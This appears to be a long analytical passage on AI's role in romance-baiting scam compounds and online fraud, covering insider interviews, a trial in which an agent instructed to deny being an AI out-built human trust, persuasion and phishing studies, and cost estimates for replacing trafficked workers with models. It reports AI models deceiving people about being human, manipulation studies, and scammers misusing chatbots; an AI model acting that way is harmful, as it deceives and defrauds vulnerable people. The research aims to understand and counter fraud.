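Gressel and colleagues divide a romance-baiting scam into three stages, which they call the hook (the search for victims), the line (weeks or months of friendly chat) and the sinker (the closer's push to invest). For the hook, managers buy phone numbers and identities from data brokers, and workers use them to open social media accounts and message strangers. During the line, workers keep up an invented life. One survivor from Myawaddy, in Myanmar, posed as a successful woman in the beauty industry, because most men would ask little about the job and assume she was not after their money.

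The first two stages look easy to automate because the work is repetitive, mostly scripted and done in text. A Malaysian survivor described copying and pasting from prepared dialogues, though the training also covered personality tests and how to give a target "emotional value". The handover to a closer also makes automation easier, because an operator could replace the workers before it without changing anything after it.

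About 260 workers, or 87% of the Myanmar division, did this scripted chat. Gressel and colleagues apply that percentage to scam labor in general, although Akshit's team in Cambodia did not divide the work so strictly. Gressel and colleagues also write that insiders in all 145 interviews described senior specialists taking over the final stage, but in their appendix they count systematic hand-offs in 127, still a large majority. Insiders in the other 18 interviews may not have mentioned them.

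### What insiders said about AI

The interviews ran from 2022 to 2025. The researchers took notes instead of recording, to protect the insiders. Two researchers independently sorted a share of the notes by theme, and their agreement was 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Detailed questions about AI were added only in late 2024, so the findings on AI come from only the 34 insiders interviewed from then on. All 34 reported using ChatGPT in their daily work.

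At least three quarters of the 34 workers described using a chatbot for three tasks. They pasted in a rough draft and asked for a different tone, such as that of an upper-class professional. They translated messages into languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. They also pasted in a victim's chat history and asked for a suitable reply. Face-swapping software for short video calls was just as common. Most of the workers reached ChatGPT through a VPN, which hides a user's location, and managers told them to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance.

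This copying and pasting is slower than working in a program like KT. Fewer than 35% of the insiders described anything closer to automation. Some compounds had LLMs write varied opening messages, or gave workers shared prompts. Others were testing whether one worker could answer several victims at once with generated replies.

Nobody reported an AI that ran the whole line stage, let alone the whole scam. Insiders said the main obstacle was that trafficked labor was cheaper than AI. Gressel and colleagues still consider full automation inevitable, and say they saw growing automation of the hook stage and the early part of the line stage. The current evidence for their forecast is mostly small tests that a minority of insiders described.

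Interviews with former workers are also a poor way to find out whether any operation has replaced its chat staff with software, because one that had would leave few survivors to interview. The 30 higher-ranking insiders, who included AI specialists, were better placed to know, but only about their own syndicates and what they had heard about others. The same team's later paper, *The Industrialization of Messaging Scams in the LLM Era* (2026), dates the interviews from 2022 to 2026 and still describes ChatGPT as a tool for polishing, translating and drafting. Like the earlier paper, it counts 145 insiders, so it probably adds little new evidence.

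### The seven-day trial

For the trial, the researchers recruited 36 volunteers from the lead author's university in India and its networks. Four took part in a pilot. Ten of the other 32 withdrew, leaving 22 people from 12 countries, most of whom had a degree.

The researchers told participants that the study was about how people form relationships online. Each participant texted with two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. Both partners followed a plan based on scam playbooks and real victims' chats, but kept to friendship rather than romance. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, who chatted as part of their regular work.

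The AI partner was an agent that used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 to write messages and OpenAI's GPT-4o mainly to summarize earlier conversations. The agent had an invented biography, and additional software made the length and timing of its messages look human. The researchers instructed it to deny being an AI, and it did.

At the end of the week, participants rated statements about each partner from 1 to 5. The average trust score was 3.78 for the AI and 3.31 for the human, according to the WIRED article *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (Greenberg, 2026). The p-values below give the probability of a gap at least this large if people trusted both partners equally. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05.

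| Measure | A typical statement | p |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional trust | I could talk freely to this partner | 0.004 |
| Connection | Talking to this partner made me feel less lonely | 0.020 |
| Reliableness | This partner would keep a promise | 0.076 |
| Trust online | I felt comfortable sharing personal details | 0.085 |
| Overall | Average of the scales | 0.007 |

The AI scored higher on every scale, but its leads on reliableness and online trust were not statistically significant. With five tests, a stricter threshold of 0.01 would be sensible, and only emotional trust and the overall score meet it. The clearest result is that people found the AI the better listener. There is less evidence that they found it more dependable, and dependability probably matters more to someone deciding whether to send money.

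On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fake investment site. Of the 22 participants, 46% (about ten) installed the AI's app and 18% (about four) installed the human's. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant but give no p-value. Every participant received both requests, so the significance depends on how many people installed one app and refused the other. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, an exact test gives p = 0.03. If one of the four refused the AI, p is 0.07, and if all four did, it is 0.18.

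Greenberg reports that only one participant realized unaided that a partner was an AI. A few others became suspicious, but nearly all of them decided that the partner was human. When the AI forgot someone's name, apologizing for being forgetful was enough to settle the doubt. Once the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants picked the right one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, but only about 11 would have been right by guessing, so the chats must have contained usable clues. A warning beforehand might have helped people notice them. Real victims would find it harder to spot an AI because they have no second partner for comparison.

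### Weak points of the trial

The ten withdrawals are less serious than they appear because Gressel and colleagues say that people left for lack of time or interest, and each person had both partners, so leaving removed a rating of both the AI and the human. But the withdrawals do make both partners look more successful, since a target who loses interest in a real scam is a failure for the chat worker. If everyone who left had refused both requests, the compliance rates would be 31% for the AI and 13% for the human.

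The two requests also differed, because the researchers wanted to avoid making participants suspicious with identical ones. The AI asked people to try a productivity app that it claimed to have worked on, while the human recommended a puzzle game. Trying a friend's own work is a favor, but people can ignore a game recommendation without offending anyone. Swapping the requests for half of the participants would have shown how much the difference mattered.

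Neither request cost anything. The partners had also introduced themselves as part of the study team, so participants had good reason to think the apps were safe. The 46% therefore does not show how many people would send money to a stranger who texted them, and Gressel and colleagues do not claim that it does.

Press accounts have made the human partners sound more skilled than they were. Greenberg writes that the researchers describe the human partner as an expert in romance scams, and the Vice article *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds* (Prada, 2026) refers to a "human scammer". Gressel and colleagues say that their staff probably did worse than a real syndicate would, because they lacked months of practice and the desperation of forced labor. If so, the AI's lead over experienced scammers would be smaller, and might disappear.

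An average chat worker may not be as good as the university staff, who were rested, wrote in English to people who spoke it, and were under no threat of beatings. Koorimannil chatted with more than 100 people at once in languages he did not know, while guards walked between the desks. Haoyu was 16 and had just learned to type. An LLM that matched the university staff could well outperform workers like these, but nobody has tested one against them.

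Participants also sent 70 to 80% of their messages to the AI. They may have preferred it, as the researchers think, or it may just have written more often and started more conversations. The human staff had no quota and may have done little more than the study required. A scam operator may not care about the reason, since quotas and beatings are partly meant to make workers persistent.

The models are now old, and newer ones are more capable, though not necessarily easier to misuse. Greenberg reports that the same team recently instructed newer models to pose as humans and then questioned them. Gemini 3.1 Pro never admitted to being an AI. ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 did when the questioner told them that using AI to deceive people was unethical. When simply asked whether they were bots, ChatGPT admitted it in fewer than half of the conversations and Claude never did.

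Anthropic told Greenberg that the model in the trial was no longer available, and that Claude Opus 5 had responded appropriately in 97% of simulated romance scam conversations. The researchers replied that this figure probably covers complete scams, including the request for money, and that friendly chat is much less conspicuous. In their own test, safety filters caught none of the trust-building conversations, which supports their claim about friendly chat, but the filters were older ones.

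### Larger and newer experiments

Later experiments have much larger samples, but they test persuasion or phishing instead of friendship. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough, with four experiments and 6,923 participants. In the first, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, texted with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something unrelated.

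Ordinary online workers shifted opinions by 4.7 points, the best performers in a persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite competitive debaters by 8.3. AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. In a later experiment, it also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. This is a stronger test than the comparison with university staff, because the human persuaders were skilled and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

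Most of the AI's lead came from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. A chatbot posing as a friend or girlfriend on WhatsApp needs the same limits, because a real person wouldn't send 300 words within a second. Gressel and colleagues' agent wrote 10 to 30 words at a time and waited minutes before sending them.

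An LLM that ties with coached debaters is more persuasive than a scam operator needs. The debaters shifted opinions by 9.7 points, about twice as much as ordinary online workers did in the earlier experiment, and chat workers are probably more like the online workers than the debaters. The comparison is across two experiments and concerns policy arguments, so it is only a rough guide to how an LLM would compare with a worker trying to win someone's affection.

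In the fourth experiment, participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after chatting with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised average donations by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. This shows that AI can outdo professionals at persuading people to give money as well as at changing opinions. But participants were giving a small bonus to a real charity, whereas a romance scam asks people for their savings.

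Participants could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims barely correlated with participants' sense that the persuader had lied (0.05, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). False claims were also about as persuasive as true ones. The effects on opinion faded a great deal over five to ten months, but a scammer needs the victim's trust only until the victim pays.

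*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) tested deception directly. In the study, 888 people took a quiz and earned more for correct answers, while 354 others were paid for persuading quiz takers. On a random half of the questions, the persuader had to steer the quiz taker toward a wrong answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the same job with a separate group of quiz takers and was more persuasive than the paid humans.

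AI's advantage disappears across the wider literature. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled studies that compared messages by LLMs and by people, and found an average difference of almost zero (0.02 standard deviations). About three quarters of the variation between results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that early AI systems were on average no more persuasive than people, so older results may hold the average down. Their finding that speed and length matter suggests another reason, since an AI limited to one short message cannot use either. The pooled result is still a good reason not to assume that AI is more persuasive in every setting.

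Phishing experiments measure how people react to a single email. For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and 12 people (11%) clicked on a link. They describe these people as "compromised", but a click only opened a page explaining the study. They sent no human-written emails for comparison, so the result shows that AI-written phishing can work, but not whether human-written emails would have worked better.

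*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compares real and LLM-written spear-phishing emails (ones tailored to a particular target), using suspicion ratings from 70 participants. People who saw the real emails rated them 1.61 points more suspicious than harmless emails. Those who saw the LLM-written ones rated them 0.36 points less suspicious than harmless emails. The real emails came from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body that collects reported attacks, so they may include too many that people had found easy to spot. Participants also had no links to click, and people asked to judge an email probably read it more carefully than usual.

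### Parts of the job without a test

None of these experiments covers the hook stage, when most targets ignore the message or drop out. Gressel and colleagues' participants had agreed to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, so they didn't have to be persuaded to reply. Some compounds already use LLMs to write opening messages, but nobody has measured whether those messages get more replies than scripted ones.

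Chat workers also register accounts with bought identities and move victims to other apps before a platform shuts the accounts down. If a victim wants a video call, the operation needs a face-swap or a stand-in. Software can do some of this, but a compound that automated the conversations would still need people to look after the accounts. The 87% is therefore better read as an upper limit on the share of that division's staff a chatbot could replace.

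The trial lasted a week, but a line stage usually takes weeks or months. An agent that forgets details such as names has more chances to contradict itself over that time. Some operations move much faster, such as Akshit's team, which asked for money after three or four days. A week is long enough for scams like theirs.

The sinker stage has been tested least directly, because no ethics board would let researchers steal from participants. The closest evidence on financial decisions is in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which reports nine Google DeepMind studies with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. Participants discussed a question about finance, health or public policy with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, and then faced a decision involving real money. Talking to the model changed people's beliefs and behavior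 more than reading information cards did. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not reliably predict its success, and results differed between countries and topics. The studies did not include human persuaders, so they cannot show whether a human closer would have done better.

Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that closing takes improvisation and a feel for the victim's mood, and that a mistake can waste weeks of work. Closers are also only part of the other 13% of staff, so replacing them would save little and risk the whole take. An operator who starts automating would therefore keep the closers and begin with the chat workers, most of whom, in the researchers' interviews, had been trafficked.

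## When software becomes cheaper than a scam worker

Insiders told Gressel and colleagues in late 2024 or 2025 that trafficked labor was still cheaper than AI, but they gave no figures. The comparison is between the monthly cost of holding a worker and the price of having a model write the same messages. Model prices change every few months, so the answer could be different now.

### The monthly cost of a captive

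An operator who buys a worker pays once and then has to keep that person. The monthly cost is

purchase price ÷ months held + pay + food and housing + guards, managers and bribes

Survivors have reported some of these amounts. Hongxi's compound paid $4,500 for him and Akshit's paid $5,000. Workers' pay ranged from nothing to $800 for meeting a full target, and was occasionally higher. Hansen says the fixed costs are high and lists housing, food, security, transport and the salaries of team leaders and managers. He adds that officials throughout Cambodia take bribes, but he gives no amounts. The last two cost rows in the table are therefore guesses, as is the number of months held, although 18 months matches the contract one Bangladeshi survivor had to sign.

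| Monthly cost per worker | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase price ÷ months held | 4,500 ÷ 18 = $250 | 5,000 ÷ 12 = $417 | 5,000 ÷ 6 = $833 |
| Pay | $0 | $300 | $800 |
| Food and housing (assumed) | $75 | $150 | $250 |
| Guards, managers and bribes (assumed) | $75 | $150 | $300 |
| Total | $400 | $1,017 | $2,183 |

About $1,000 a month is a reasonable estimate of what a scam worker costs an operator, but ransoms could lower the net cost. Gressel and colleagues report that one insider's family paid $40,000 to get the insider out of Myanmar. If one captive in 20 brought in that much, ransoms would average $2,000 per captive, or about $167 a month over a year. An operator who replaces captives with software gives up this income.

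### The price of the same messages

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word, and they charge more for text the model writes than for text it reads. In a long chat, nearly all the cost comes from reading, because the program must resend the instructions and conversation history to the model for every reply.

The agent in Gressel and colleagues' trial wrote messages of 10 to 30 words. For each one, it sent the model a backstory, the day's agenda, a summary of every earlier day, the last 20 messages from before that day, and every message since. That is probably about 5,000 tokens. The agent also made other requests, for example to decide whether to revive a chat that had gone quiet, so the estimate below doubles the input to 10,000 tokens per message and allows 100 tokens of output.

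The other assumption is that a worker writes 2,000 messages a day, or 60,000 a month. That is one every 27 seconds through a 15-hour shift, probably more than most people could manage, which makes the AI look more expensive than it would be in practice. A worker running 100 chats at once would send each target 20 messages a day.

The prices come from Anthropic's *Pricing*, as of November 2026, and OpenAI's *Pricing*, as of September.

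| Model | Price per million tokens, read / written | Cost of 60,000 messages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $63 |
| GPT-4o mini (2024) | $0.15 / $0.60 | $94 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 | $127 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $1,260 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | $2.50 / $10 | $1,560 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $2,520 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $6,300 |

The insiders' claim was right if they meant GPT-4o, which cost about one and a half times as much as a typical captive, but it was already wrong for GPT-4o mini, a weaker model on sale at the time.

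The claim no longer holds for the cheap models of late 2026. Haiku 5.5 costs less than a sixth of the lowest estimate for a captive, and it would still be cheaper if each message required five times as much text. Nobody has tested Haiku on befriending strangers, and Anthropic recommends it for simpler tasks such as sorting text. Sonnet 5.5, a stronger model, can also be affordable because Anthropic charges 95% less for text the model has recently processed, and most of the text in a chat is repeated. If nine tenths of the input qualified for the discount, Sonnet would cost about $350, which is also below the lowest estimate for a captive. Only the most expensive models clearly cost more than a person.

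Managers who avoid Chinese models out of fear pay little extra. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists repeated text at 0.7 to 1.4 cents per million tokens for its V4 Flash model, and Haiku costs one cent for the same amount.

An automated operation has other costs. Someone has to build and maintain the software and replace the accounts that AI companies ban. If that person costs $5,000 a month (another guess), that comes to $19 for each of the roughly 260 chat workers in the Myanmar division, but $625 per worker for a team of eight like Akshit's. Large operations therefore have more reason to automate. Both kinds of operation need social media accounts, and insiders say an identity for setting one up costs $70 to $100.

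Operators may also be slow to switch because they have already paid for their captives. Keeping a captive who receives no wage costs perhaps $150 a month in the low case, not much more than Luna. Guards are also a shared cost, since a compound that replaces half its captives still has to guard the rest.

### Who becomes worth targeting

Cheaper chat also changes which people scammers can profitably talk to. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley analyzed the economics of an older fraud, the email that promises a share of a fortune in return for an advance payment. He starts from the fact that sending the emails costs almost nothing, while answering replies takes labor.

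Suppose a share d of those who reply would eventually pay, and the rest never will. Talking to someone costs C. Each person who pays leaves a net profit of G, and each of the others leaves a loss of C. The average result per reply is

d × G − (1 − d) × C

which is above zero only if

d > C ÷ (G + C)

So if 1% of people would pay, the net profit from each of them must be at least 99 times the cost of a chat. G + C is the full sum the victim pays, which is R in the entry condition, so the rule simplifies to d × R > C.

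We can set R, the amount taken from each victim, at $2,000, in line with the few thousand dollars that Akshit's victims usually lost. At $20 a chat, a figure Herley uses as an example, a scammer profits only if more than 1% of the people who reply would pay. At $0.50 a chat, that threshold falls to 0.025%, or one in 4,000. If one person in 1,000 would pay, the scammer loses money at $20 a chat but makes money at $0.50.

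Herley used this rule to explain why 51% of the scam emails in one online collection mentioned Nigeria, a country that many people associate with fraud. A more believable story would bring in more victims, but also many more people who chat for a while and then back out, and each of them takes up labor. An absurd story puts them off at the start. Chat workers solve the same problem by hand when they drop people who are poor or suspicious. A scammer with a cheap enough model has less reason to put anyone off, so opening messages should become more plausible and doubtful people should start getting weeks of attention.

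The cost estimates above suggest a smaller drop than the one from $20 to $0.50. A captive who costs $1,017 a month and completes 50 chats does cost about $20 a chat. But at Koorimannil's pace of 100 chats at once, four days each, the captive would complete 750 a month, at $1.36 a chat. The same chat costs about 8 cents on Haiku and $1.68 on Sonnet at full price. On Haiku, the needed share would then fall from an already very low 0.07% to 0.004%, which is still a sixteenfold change.

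Closers limit the savings further. Suppose one chat in 50 reaches a closer, whose time costs $50 per victim. That adds $1 to the average cost of every chat, whether a worker or software wrote the earlier messages. Switching to software then cuts the total cost per chat from $2.36 to $1.08, so the operator can target groups in which victims are about half as common as before, rather than a sixteenth as common.

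Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, calls an attack scalable if its cost grows much more slowly than the number of people attacked, as with mass email. Advance-fee fraud starts this way, but every reply then adds labor. An LLM can make the conversation scalable too, but it does not move the stolen money. In bank fraud, Herley notes, a money mule can be used only once or twice before the transfers start to bounce, so the supply of mules limits what thieves can do with stolen passwords. Operators who find far more victims will need more ways to launder the money.

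His model also treats the risk of arrest as negligible and gives little indication of how many groups lie just below the old threshold. Kinetz (2026) offers a hint in *Four days to make victims fall in love*, which lists Koorimannil's targets, including a widowed tailor in Kurdistan, a pastry chef in Turkey and a dairy farmer in Georgia. These are not the rich retirees usually associated with romance-baiting scams. Cheap translation seems to have made them worth messaging, but nobody knows whom the same compound targeted before it had the software. Targeting people with small savings also lowers R, which raises the share of victims the operator needs.

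### More chats, more jobs?

Jobs increase only if the number of worthwhile chats grows faster than the number each worker can handle. Suppose 1,000 workers handle 100 chats each, and software raises that to 400 each. Employment then grows only if the number of worthwhile chats more than quadruples, from 100,000 to over 400,000. If it rises to 300,000, operators need 750 workers, and if it rises to 600,000, they need 1,500.

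Under Herley's rule, quartering the labor cost of a chat quarters the share of victims an operator needs to break even among the people it contacts. The people who become worth contacting may greatly outnumber those who already were. Competition between compounds for the same victims has the opposite effect, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

This reasoning applies only while each chat still needs a person. Once a model runs the conversation alone, a scam operation can handle ten times as many chats by paying the AI company more, without hiring more chat workers.

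In the Myanmar division, 87% of the 300 staff work in the first two stages. If software took over both, 13% would remain, or about 40 people. With the same number of victims, the division would have about 7.7 times as many victims per employee (1 ÷ 0.13). It would need 7.7 times as many victims to employ 300 people again, and the new employees would be closers, managers, launderers and technicians. If another 30 people had to stay to look after the social media accounts, 70 would remain and the multiple would be 4.3.

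Some people expect the number of workers to fall much further. Frank on Fraud's *How A Fully Automated Pig Butchering AI Scam Factory Might Work* (2026), a post on a fraud-industry blog, describes a hypothetical operation of three to five people, with one or two running the bots and a couple laundering cryptocurrency. Gressel and colleagues expect people to keep handling the final stage, in which case a staff of five could manage only a few victims at a time.

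Automating chat should raise wages for closers, as long as humans still do the closing, and lower them for willing chat workers. Cheap chat sends closers more victims who are already prepared, which makes each closer more valuable. Many closers came by choice and can leave for a competitor, so operators would have to pay them more. Closers would lose this advantage if models learned to close. No operator has a reason to pay a willing chat worker $800 a month for work that a model does for $63.

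Captives earn little or no wage, so the effect would show up in the price compounds pay for them. A compound will pay $5,000 for someone only if that person brings in at least that much more than the next best option. Software can raise the price by helping a captive handle more chats, but it lowers the price if it does the captive's job.

### Would there be less trafficking?

The hopeful argument is that nobody will kidnap people to do a job that software does more cheaply. A reader called this possibility a "glimmer of hope" in a comment on Schneier (2026), *LLM-Based Social Engineering Scams*, a blog post about the Cambodian network that OpenAI banned. The cost comparison supports the argument. Gressel and colleagues add that operators would also avoid raids, since software needs no compound.

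In *AI may replace people in Southeast Asia's scam complexes* (Ang, 2025), Ling Li, a researcher who also worked on the Gressel study, thinks LLMs may eventually take over the later steps of the scam. Li worries that governments would then lose interest, because outrage over particular cases, such as the kidnapping of the Chinese actor Wang Xing in Thailand in January 2025, has done much to push them into action. Li also points out that police would have fewer informants, because workers who escape are among the few people who know what happens inside the complexes. If Li is right, automation could reduce trafficking but increase fraud.

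How much interest governments would lose depends on why they act now. Hansen attributes the pressure on Cambodia to the many fraud victims in wealthy Western and East Asian countries. Americans alone lost $5.6 billion to cryptocurrency scams in 2023. If he is right, the pressure would continue even if scams no longer used captive workers, and would grow if automation brought more victims. Li's argument is stronger for countries such as Ethiopia or Nepal, whose citizens are involved mainly as recruits, than for the United States.

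Stephanie Baroud, an analyst at INTERPOL, doubts that trafficking would fall at all. She told Ang that criminal networks would put their established trafficking routes to other uses, and that AI would "simply reshape" the problem. Some of that seems likely, because recruiters and smugglers would still have their contacts, and Hansen notes that fish processing and garment making also use trafficked labor. But those industries would have to pay enough to keep the traffickers in business. If they offered much less than $5,000 a person, some recruiters would presumably give up, and trafficking would still fall, though by less than the number of scam jobs.

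The transition could also harm people already held in scam compounds. Operators can still demand ransom for captives whose work is no longer valuable, so they might seek money from more families before releasing anyone.

So far the evidence best fits a third possibility, in which the workforce stays about the same size and reaches more victims. The tools known to be in use at compounds mostly help workers write more messages in more languages, and in July 2026 the head of the UN's migration agency was still warning of active recruitment. That could change quickly, because software has only recently become cheaper than workers and operators need time to build the systems.

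The price of a captive would be the most useful thing to watch, because police raids and automation can both empty a compound but should affect the price differently. Raids make workers scarcer without reducing demand for them, so the price should rise, apart from a short dip if closing compounds sell off their captives. Automation reduces demand, so the price should fall along with the number of workers. If compounds keep their workers and use software to reach more people, the price should hold steady or rise while the number of victims per worker grows.

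Staff lists from raided compounds would help show whether the remaining workforce is more skilled. A compound that has cut its chat workers should hold mostly closers, technicians and launderers, with fewer guards, and advertisements for closers should offer more money. Researchers already ask survivors what their compound paid for them. If they also recorded the year, nationality, job and number of chats per shift each time, the data would do much to settle the argument.

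## Fraud and hacking communities outside the compounds

Outside the compounds, most people take up online crime without being trafficked, often in places where many others already do it. The work needs only a phone and an internet connection, so it could in principle be done anywhere. It clusters partly because fluent English and coding skills are more common in some places than others, and AI can now supply some of both.

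### Where offenders live

Maps of attacks don't reliably show where the attackers are. *Exploring the global geography of cybercrime and its driving forces* (2023) mapped internet addresses linked to cybercrime and placed most of them in high-income regions, with few in most of Africa. But an address only identifies the machine an attack came through. Someone in Romania can send spam from hijacked American computers, with links to fake websites hosted in China. Court records identify offenders, but they overrepresent countries that prosecute more.

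*Mapping the global geography of cybercrime with the World Cybercrime Index* (Bruce, Lusthaus and colleagues, 2024) is based on a survey of cybercrime experts. Of the 245 people approached, 92 completed the survey between March and October 2021. All had spent at least five years tracking offenders or investigating their crimes. For each of five types of crime, including scams and money laundering, the experts named up to five countries where the most significant offenders live. They then rated those offenders from 1 to 10 for impact, professionalism and technical skill.

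A country's score for one type of crime is its average rating, times the share of the 92 experts who named it, times ten. If half of them name a country and rate it 8 on average, it scores 8 × 0.5 × 10 = 40. The overall scores work out to the average of the scores for the five types of crime.

| Country (overall rank) | Overall | Technical products | Attacks and extortion | Data theft | Scams | Money laundering |
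|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia (1) | 58.4 | 82.2 | 81.3 | 65.2 | 21.7 | 41.6 |
| Nigeria (5) | 21.3 | 7.9 | 8.4 | 23.0 | 52.2 | 14.9 |
| Romania (6) | 14.8 | 17.8 | 9.2 | 22.5 | 13.2 | 11.5 |
| North Korea (7) | 10.6 | 8.7 | 25.3 | 13.0 | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| India (10) | 6.1 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 6.8 | 12.8 | 3.0 |

Countries specialize, with Russia leading in technical products such as malicious software and Nigeria in scams. Neighbors also tend to appear together. Russia, Ukraine, Belarus, Moldova and Romania form one unbroken block, and all five are in the top 15. Federico Varese, one of the researchers, told the University of Oxford (2024) that cybercrime is "embedded within particular contexts", much like other organized crime.

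The scores depend heavily on which countries the experts thought to name. They imply that about 70 of the 92 experts named Nigeria as a leading source of scams, but only about 17 named India. Yet the experts who named India for any type of crime rated its impact at 7.9, close to Nigeria's 8.3. Of the experts who gave a nationality, 39 were European and 27 North American, compared with 11 from the Asia-Pacific region and eight from Africa. European investigators would rarely see fraud by Indians against other Indians, so India's tenth place may be too low.

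The index dates from 2021, so it is most useful as a record of where offenders were before LLMs became widely available. Cambodia and Myanmar are not in its top 15, although scam compounds there now hold a large share of the world's fraud workers. Either the experts overlooked the compounds or the industry has become much larger since.

### Yahoo Boys in Nigeria

Young Nigerian men who live off online fraud are known as Yahoo Boys, after the email service that reached the country in the early 2000s. Spanish reporter Carlos Barragán spent months with some of them in Ikotun, a poor neighborhood of Lagos, after a man posing as an American soldier courted his mother online. In the On Point radio interview *'The Yahoo Boys' behind online romance scams* (2026), he says he expected a sophisticated ring but mostly found men of about 19 or 20 sending thousands of Facebook messages.

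One of them, Aziz, started at 14. He was playing on a cheap phone when an older friend told him he was wasting his time and should "do Yahoo". He was soon posing as a white woman and writing to American men. His mother sold food on the street, and the family could no longer afford meat. Another, Biggie, was 30 and had never had any other job. His mother earned perhaps $100 a month at a market, while one of his targets was a doctor making $40,000 a month. Barragán mentions honest workers who get by on 30,000 naira a month, less than 30 euros.

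*Examining fifty cases of convicted online romance fraud offenders* (Soares and Lazarus, 2024) covers the court files of 50 men convicted in 2023 and 2024 after investigations by the Economic and Financial Crimes Commission (EFCC), Nigeria's financial crime agency. Most were between 18 and 26. Thirty-seven were undergraduates and another eight had graduated. Forty had learned to commit fraud from friends, two from a brother, two by browsing online, one from a Telegram group and one at a training academy.

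Their victims lost $31,488 in total, or about $630 per offender. That is roughly six months' income for Biggie's mother, or at least a year and a half's income at 30,000 naira a month. It is still little to earn from a career in fraud, because fraudsters lose part of the money when they launder it. The files may understate what they took, since prosecutors need to prove only some of it. These 50 offenders worked alone, and people who steal more may be better at avoiding arrest or paying their way out of it.

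Some Nigerian fraud is much bigger. *Police bust money laundering networks involved in $2m fraud, arrest 8* (Oduah, 2026) reports that in October 2026 police arrested eight people over romance and investment scams that had cost victims abroad more than $2 million. Newcomers are more likely to notice the successes. Barragán describes teenagers in Ikotun with new iPhones and designer clothes, some getting out of a Lexus, and everyone there knows where the money came from. Twenty-nine of the 50 convicted men used iPhones. Soares and Lazarus suggest that the brand made them more credible, but victims see little of the phone, so status at home seems a more likely reason.

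Neighbors and officials profit too. Barragán says police in Ikotun sometimes dress as Yahoo Boys to find out who has just been paid, then take him to a cash machine and empty his account. Hotel managers, club owners and boutiques also profit, by less threatening means. Former senator Babafemi Ojudu told Abdulrasheed (2026, *Why Internet fraudsters are fleeing Ekiti*) that a significant part of the urban economy in Ekiti, a state in southwestern Nigeria, had come to depend on fraudsters' spending. A bribe does less damage than a prison sentence, so it means a lower F in the entry condition.

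Soares and Lazarus see the fifty convictions as a challenge to the claim that weak law enforcement explains Nigerian fraud. The convictions cannot settle the question, because nobody knows how many offenders escaped conviction. Soares also works for the Economic and Financial Crimes Commission (EFCC), the Nigerian agency that investigates and prosecutes fraud.

### Schools for fraud

Some Nigerians learn online fraud in underground schools called "hustle kingdoms". The idea goes back to the 1980s and 1990s, when a "chairman" rented an office and paid for supplies, and junior scammers wrote the letters and faxes.

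*Pathways, pressure, and profit* (2025) is a close study of one modern fraud school, based on files from the case in which a court convicted its owner and students. The school occupied a five-bedroom house in Akwa Ibom, in southern Nigeria, according to the University of the Western Cape. Most students were between 16 and 23 and joined through friends, family and acquaintances. They paid no fees and received food and a bed, but owed the owner a share of their later earnings. The lessons covered romance scams, hijacking social media accounts and business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a boss or supplier and asks a company for a payment.

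Most of the students had only a secondary education, while nearly all of the 50 romance fraudsters had been to university. An undergraduate probably knows someone who can teach him for free, while a school leaver with no money may find room and board more attractive. But both groups are small and seem to come from the same part of the country, so the contrast may not hold elsewhere.

In The African Mirror's *Forced labour in West African cybercrime academies* (2026), criminologist Suleman Lazarus reports that the students could go out only for approved purposes, could not make calls and did not know how much they had earned. There were no armed guards, but the chairman made them swear oaths invoking juju, a traditional spiritual practice, and warned that anyone who left would bring lasting spiritual harm on himself and his family. *Degrees of entrapment in Hustle Kingdoms* (Lazarus, Soares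 and Button, 2026) places such schools on a spectrum between free choice and the captivity of Southeast Asian compounds.

Much of this comes from statements by defendants, who have an obvious reason to say they could not leave. Still, a chairman who has housed and fed a student for months has a strong reason to keep him until he pays. Owners of scam compounds hold workers to similar debts.

### AI lessons from the old teachers

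OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes accounts the company banned, including some in networks that were probably in Nigeria. One network posed as an investment firm and used ChatGPT to write and translate messages and to fill its website. Another asked for step-by-step advice on how to reach wealthy people in Latin America through social media ads, hide its location and get around the platforms' restrictions. It also asked ChatGPT to check its ads against a platform's public rules.

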